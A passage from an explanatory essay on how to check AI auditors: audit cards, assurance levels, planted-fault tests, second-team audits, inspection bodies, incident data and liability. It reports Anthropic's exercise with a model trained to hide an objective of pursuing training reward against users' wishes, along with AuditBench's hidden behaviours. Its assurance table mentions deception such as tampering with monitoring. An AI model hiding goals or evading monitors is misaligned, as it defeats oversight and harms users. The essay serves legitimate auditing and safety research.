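| Access and resources | Access to the system, time, computing power and funding | The assessor never saw a real customer message |
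| Integrity | How the company selected and paid the auditor | The vendor picked the assessor and paid its fee |
| Review | Who checked the work and how to report errors | Nobody outside the assessor's firm read the report |

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports on AI models, written between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They gave each component of a report 0 if it was missing, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account. The average score was 0.86. Most reports explained what the evaluators had tested and how, but the average was 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, and no report got full marks for either. Three reports gave some detail about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, mostly about the people hired for comparison with the model. No report stated what would make its results obsolete.

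These scores measure how much a report discloses, so an evaluator who explained why nobody had reviewed the work would receive the full score for review. The sample ends in early 2025, and METR's recent reports on Anthropic are much more open about access and redactions. Evaluators had little official pressure to disclose this information. Of 21 laws, policies and other governance frameworks, eight required or recommended reporting on integrity and two on access.

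A reader could use an audit card to catch the polite judge, by seeing that an AI had marked every reply and asking for its error rates. That reader is unlikely to be a legislator, because the experts in the study reported that policymakers have little time for evaluation reports and don't read them in detail. They said evaluators use the reports more, so rival evaluators and academics are the most likely to notice a bad method.

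The form costs little compared with an audit, but Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that it could burden small evaluators and that readers can't easily verify the answers. Authorities can punish false claims, as the FTC did with Workado, but an evaluator can also fill in every box with statements that are accurate but uninformative.

### How a stated assurance level limits a claim

Readers also need to know how thoroughly the auditors investigated. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier developers. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

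| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Test one system for weeks or a few months, relying heavily on the company's statements | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Spend months repeating some of the company's own evaluations, reading records and interviewing staff | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
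| 3, high | Monitor the company for years, with full access to its models | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Verify continuously, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they expected levels 3 and 4 to become feasible in 2027 at the earliest.

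The level limits what an auditor may conclude. At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. It couldn't add that the company follows its security policy, because it has relied mostly on the company's own statements about that. A level 2 auditor could confirm that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model, because it would have checked the records. The assessor who tested the customer-service agent with 200 prompts couldn't call it "safe" at any level.

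But the levels mainly concern access, time and how far the auditor trusts the company. An auditor could spend years inside a company and still mark replies with the polite judge. Brundage and colleagues separately ask auditors to ensure that their tests measure what they claim to measure, so a buyer should look for evidence of this as well as checking the level. An auditor could also claim level 2 simply because the work took months, unless somebody checks what the auditor did.

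### Testing auditors with planted faults

Audit cards and assurance levels rely on what auditors report about themselves, whereas a planted-fault test measures how well auditors find problems. The organisers might prepare 20 customer-service agents, make ten of them leak addresses during long disputes, and give all 20 to an auditor without revealing which are faulty. They would then count the hits (faulty agents the auditor flags) and the false alarms (sound agents the auditor flags). They need both counts because an auditor that rejected every agent would have a perfect hit rate.

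Anthropic ran a blind exercise of this kind in 2025. Its researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective of doing whatever the software that scores models in training would reward, even where users would not want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that found it could study the model's internal workings and training data as well as prompt it. The fourth team could only send prompts and did not find it. This suggests that access matters a lot, though one team's failure is weak evidence. All four teams examined the same faulty model, so the exercise couldn't measure false alarms.

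Researchers have since built AuditBench, a larger collection of models with different hidden behaviours, and used it to test AI agents that carry out audits. Some tools that produced useful clues when researchers tested them separately did not help the agents find the hidden behaviour. An evaluator who has validated an AI judge therefore still needs to test the whole audit.

Small tests leave wide uncertainty. An auditor that finds 8 of 10 planted faults has a measured detection rate of 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%. If it also raises no false alarms on 10 sound agents, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation used for the small fingerprint pilot.

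Suppose that 100 vendors apply for certificates, 20 of their agents have a serious fault, and the auditor raises no false alarms. At a detection rate of 80%, the auditor certifies 4 faulty agents along with the 80 sound ones, so about 5% of the certificates buyers see are wrong. At 44%, it certifies 11 faulty agents and 12% of certificates are wrong. At 97%, fewer than 1% are wrong. If the auditor caught 80 of 100 planted faults, the interval for its detection rate would narrow to between 71% and 87%, provided the faults weren't all variations on one leak.

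The same design could test the advice that auditors receive. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81% of the ratings, and their comments led to one more, on outside components. The list therefore seems sensible to people in the field, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether it works in real audits. Organisers could test this by giving the list to half of a group of auditors and comparing how many planted faults each half finds.

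Planting a fault in a customer-service agent may take only a changed instruction, whereas training a frontier model to hide something takes far more work. An auditor that recognises the test can assign its best people to it, as laboratories can in proficiency testing. Organisers could prevent this by submitting faulty agents through vendors who pose as ordinary clients, if auditors have agreed to such tests as a condition of accreditation.

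### Sending in a second team

A second audit can detect problems without anyone planting them. The second team should choose its own method, because repeating the first team's procedure would catch only invented or careless results, as with the back-checks in Gujarat.

Two independent audits also allow a rough estimate of how many faults both teams missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults in the agent, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, which suggests that it detects about 60% of all faults. The estimated total is

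**12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20**

Together the teams found 16 faults, so about 4 remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that a fault one team misses is no harder than average for the other to find. If some faults are hard for everyone to find, the true total is higher than the estimate. Two teams that share an AI judge could find the same 12 faults, and the formula would wrongly give a total of 12.

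Brundage and colleagues suggest inspecting audits by having a separate auditor with equivalent access repeat them. Ideally, the second team would not see the first team's conclusions until it had written its own. Brundage and colleagues also want funders to publish how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. An open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), similarly asks every frontier company to host several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree.

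Having a second team repeat a random 5% of audits would give auditors a reason to do all of them properly, as long as they can't predict which ones will be repeated. If each audit costs $1 million, this would add an average of $50,000 per audit, while repeating every audit would double the cost. A vendor could cheat by fixing the agent before the second team arrives, so the first team should keep a copy of the version it tested or a record that identifies it.

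### Inspecting audit firms after Enron

The United States has a public inspector of financial auditors because of the Enron scandal. The energy company collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, although the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved its accounts. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the failure wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions, and blames the auditor's financial dependence on its client. Until then, US accountants had mostly reviewed one another's work. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or ban them.

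The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors review the auditors' records for some of each firm's audits. They found a serious deficiency in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and in 39% in 2024. For the four biggest firms, the figures were 26% and 20%. Such a deficiency means that the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the company's accounts may still have been correct.

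These rates do not describe all audits, because inspectors tend to choose riskier ones, but they are still surprisingly high after two decades of inspections. Some evidence suggests that inspections help. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, comparing those the PCAOB could inspect with those in countries that blocked its inspectors. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls.

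Firms have also cheated on inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and reviewed some of those audits again beforehand. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An inspector of AI auditors would have to keep its selections secret, especially if its staff hope to work for the firms they inspect.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. To resist capture, its board would include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries. According to CalMatters, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit.

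Such an inspector, like an accreditation body, would catch pseudo-rigour only by asking for evidence that the audit method works. Conrad Stosz of the evaluator Transluce said at an event summarised in Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* that companies "respond very quickly to incentives". Audit firms would too, so if inspectors mostly checked that files were complete, firms would soon produce complete files whether or not their methods worked.

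### Comparing certificates with incidents

All the checks so far rely on professionals who may share the same blind spots. Incidents provide evidence from outside that group. To use that evidence, somebody has to record which systems are certified, which method the evaluator used, how much people use each system and what goes wrong.

Suppose two evaluators have certified similar agents that handle equal numbers of conversations. Over a year, agents certified by the first cause 12 confirmed leaks, and agents certified by the second cause 3. If the agents were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time, so the first evaluator should have to explain the difference. Its clients may be riskier. A split of 4 leaks to 1 has the same ratio, but one at least that uneven would happen by chance 38% of the time.

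Incidents are therefore too rare to provide feedback in many small markets, but they are more common in frontier AI. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their experiments went wrong. Most of these were presumably minor, but minor failures can still show whether a test predicts anything. A single serious incident is also informative if investigators establish whether the evaluator's test could have caught the fault and, if so, why it didn't.

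The objection does hold for catastrophes that have never happened, where evaluators have to rely on planted faults, near misses and narrower claims.

Reporting rules also affect what anyone can learn from incidents. The EU AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems and never adapted it for general-purpose models. In 2026, badly designed experiments by AI companies led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The institute considers that this incident could plausibly fall only under the last category, harm to property or the environment.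 A lower threshold with short, standard reports would be more useful for comparing certificates.

A vendor can keep its incident count low by not looking for leaks, while one with a good complaints department will seem worse. Regulators could correct for this by having people read a random sample of real conversations from each vendor.

Incidents can also reveal harms that no audit covered. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly built assessment system could overlook the most consequential causes of risk and the harms that affect people most. It gives the example of New York's hiring law, whose scope seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. The cyberattack on Hugging Face came from unreleased models, so an audit of released products would have missed it however good its tests were.

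### Withdrawing a discredited method

Once people know that a method doesn't work, they have to deal with the results it has already produced. For decades, FBI scientists compared the chemical make-up of bullets and testified that a bullet from a crime scene matched a suspect's ammunition. In 2004 a National Academies review found that the evidence did not support much of this testimony, and the FBI abandoned the method in 2005. By then it had used the method in about 2,500 cases. The FBI did not begin a broad review of the old testimony until 2007, after journalists had investigated.

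AI evaluators could act much faster if each certificate recorded the exact method behind it. When a study showed that the polite judge misses half of all leaks, the register could flag all 40 certificates that day and notify the buyers. The assessors could then re-mark the stored replies, which would take one person less than seven hours per agent at two minutes for each of 200 replies. Because the vendors relied on the judge in good faith, it would be fair to give them a few weeks to get a new result before their certificates lapse.

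Certificates should also lapse when the system changes. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. They admit there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new assessment.

Sellers of a discredited method can avoid the consequences by changing a few prompts and releasing it as version 2. The register's operator could require new validation evidence for any method that shares the old one's judge or most of its prompts. It also helps to decide what result would trigger withdrawal, before any firm's income depends on the answer.

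### Making auditors liable for bad audits

An auditor who may have to compensate the victims of a bad audit has a reason to check its methods. But the people who rely on an audit often have no contract with the auditor. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants who had carelessly approved a company's accounts did not owe damages for negligence to a lender that had relied on those accounts, though they could still be sued for fraud. Courts in other states have since set different rules on who can sue for negligence, and a shop owner who relied on an AI certificate might find it hard to sue.

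Litigation is also slow. The fraud at the breast implant maker PIP came to light in 2010, and French appeal courts were still ruling on the certifier TÜV Rheinland's negligence in 2021. At that pace, an AI system would be long obsolete before a court ruled on its audit.

Too much liability could drive away good auditors. An auditor that charged $450,000 for a level 1 audit and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of owing $1 billion would have an expected loss of $1 million, more than twice the fee. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors would then refuse the riskiest systems, which most need independent assessment. Other auditors might accept the work because they have little to lose. A firm with $2 million in assets that owed $1 billion could go bankrupt and leave the victims with almost nothing.

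They suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, designed so that the auditor and the developer can't both escape responsibility for the same harm. But an auditor could defend the polite judge as best practice if every other auditor used it too. Legislators could deny protection to an auditor who had no evidence that its method worked, or who ignored published evidence that it didn't. Published results from planted-fault tests would then matter in court, because an auditor could no longer use not knowing about a published weakness as a defense. Mandatory insurance would ensure there was money to pay victims.

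### Secrecy, scarce evaluators and cost

Companies object that these checks would expose trade secrets and dangerous information. The concern is fair for repeat audits and inspections, which require another group of people to see a company's confidential records. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises or splitting sensitive material between teams. Brundage and colleagues also describe trials in which Anthropic and the UK AISI used secure hardware to run evaluations without either side revealing its test or model to the other, though so far only on small models outside commercial use. The objection is much weaker for planted-fault tests. The organisers build the faulty systems themselves, so publishing the share of faults an auditor found reveals nothing about any client.

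The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve. Fathom reports that speakers at its briefing considered the field dramatically under-resourced and compared it with the staff of the PCAOB alone. While evaluators are repeating someone else's audit, they can't carry out a new one, so requiring a second team for every audit could leave some systems unaudited. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more than the field can supply encourages auditors to cut corners. They suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, to take part in audits. A planted-fault test would suit these newcomers because someone without a reputation could use it to show that they find more faults than an established firm.

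Like California's registration fees, the fixed costs of cards, tests and inspections would burden small firms most. A public body could build the planted-fault systems once and let every auditor use them for free. The PCAOB is one model for funding this. Most of its money comes from fees on listed companies in proportion to their market value, so small audit firms don't have to bear the cost. Tech Policy Press published a similar idea for AI, a common fund that frontier companies would pay into. The fund is meant to pay for independent assessments, but it could also cover repeat audits of a random sample.
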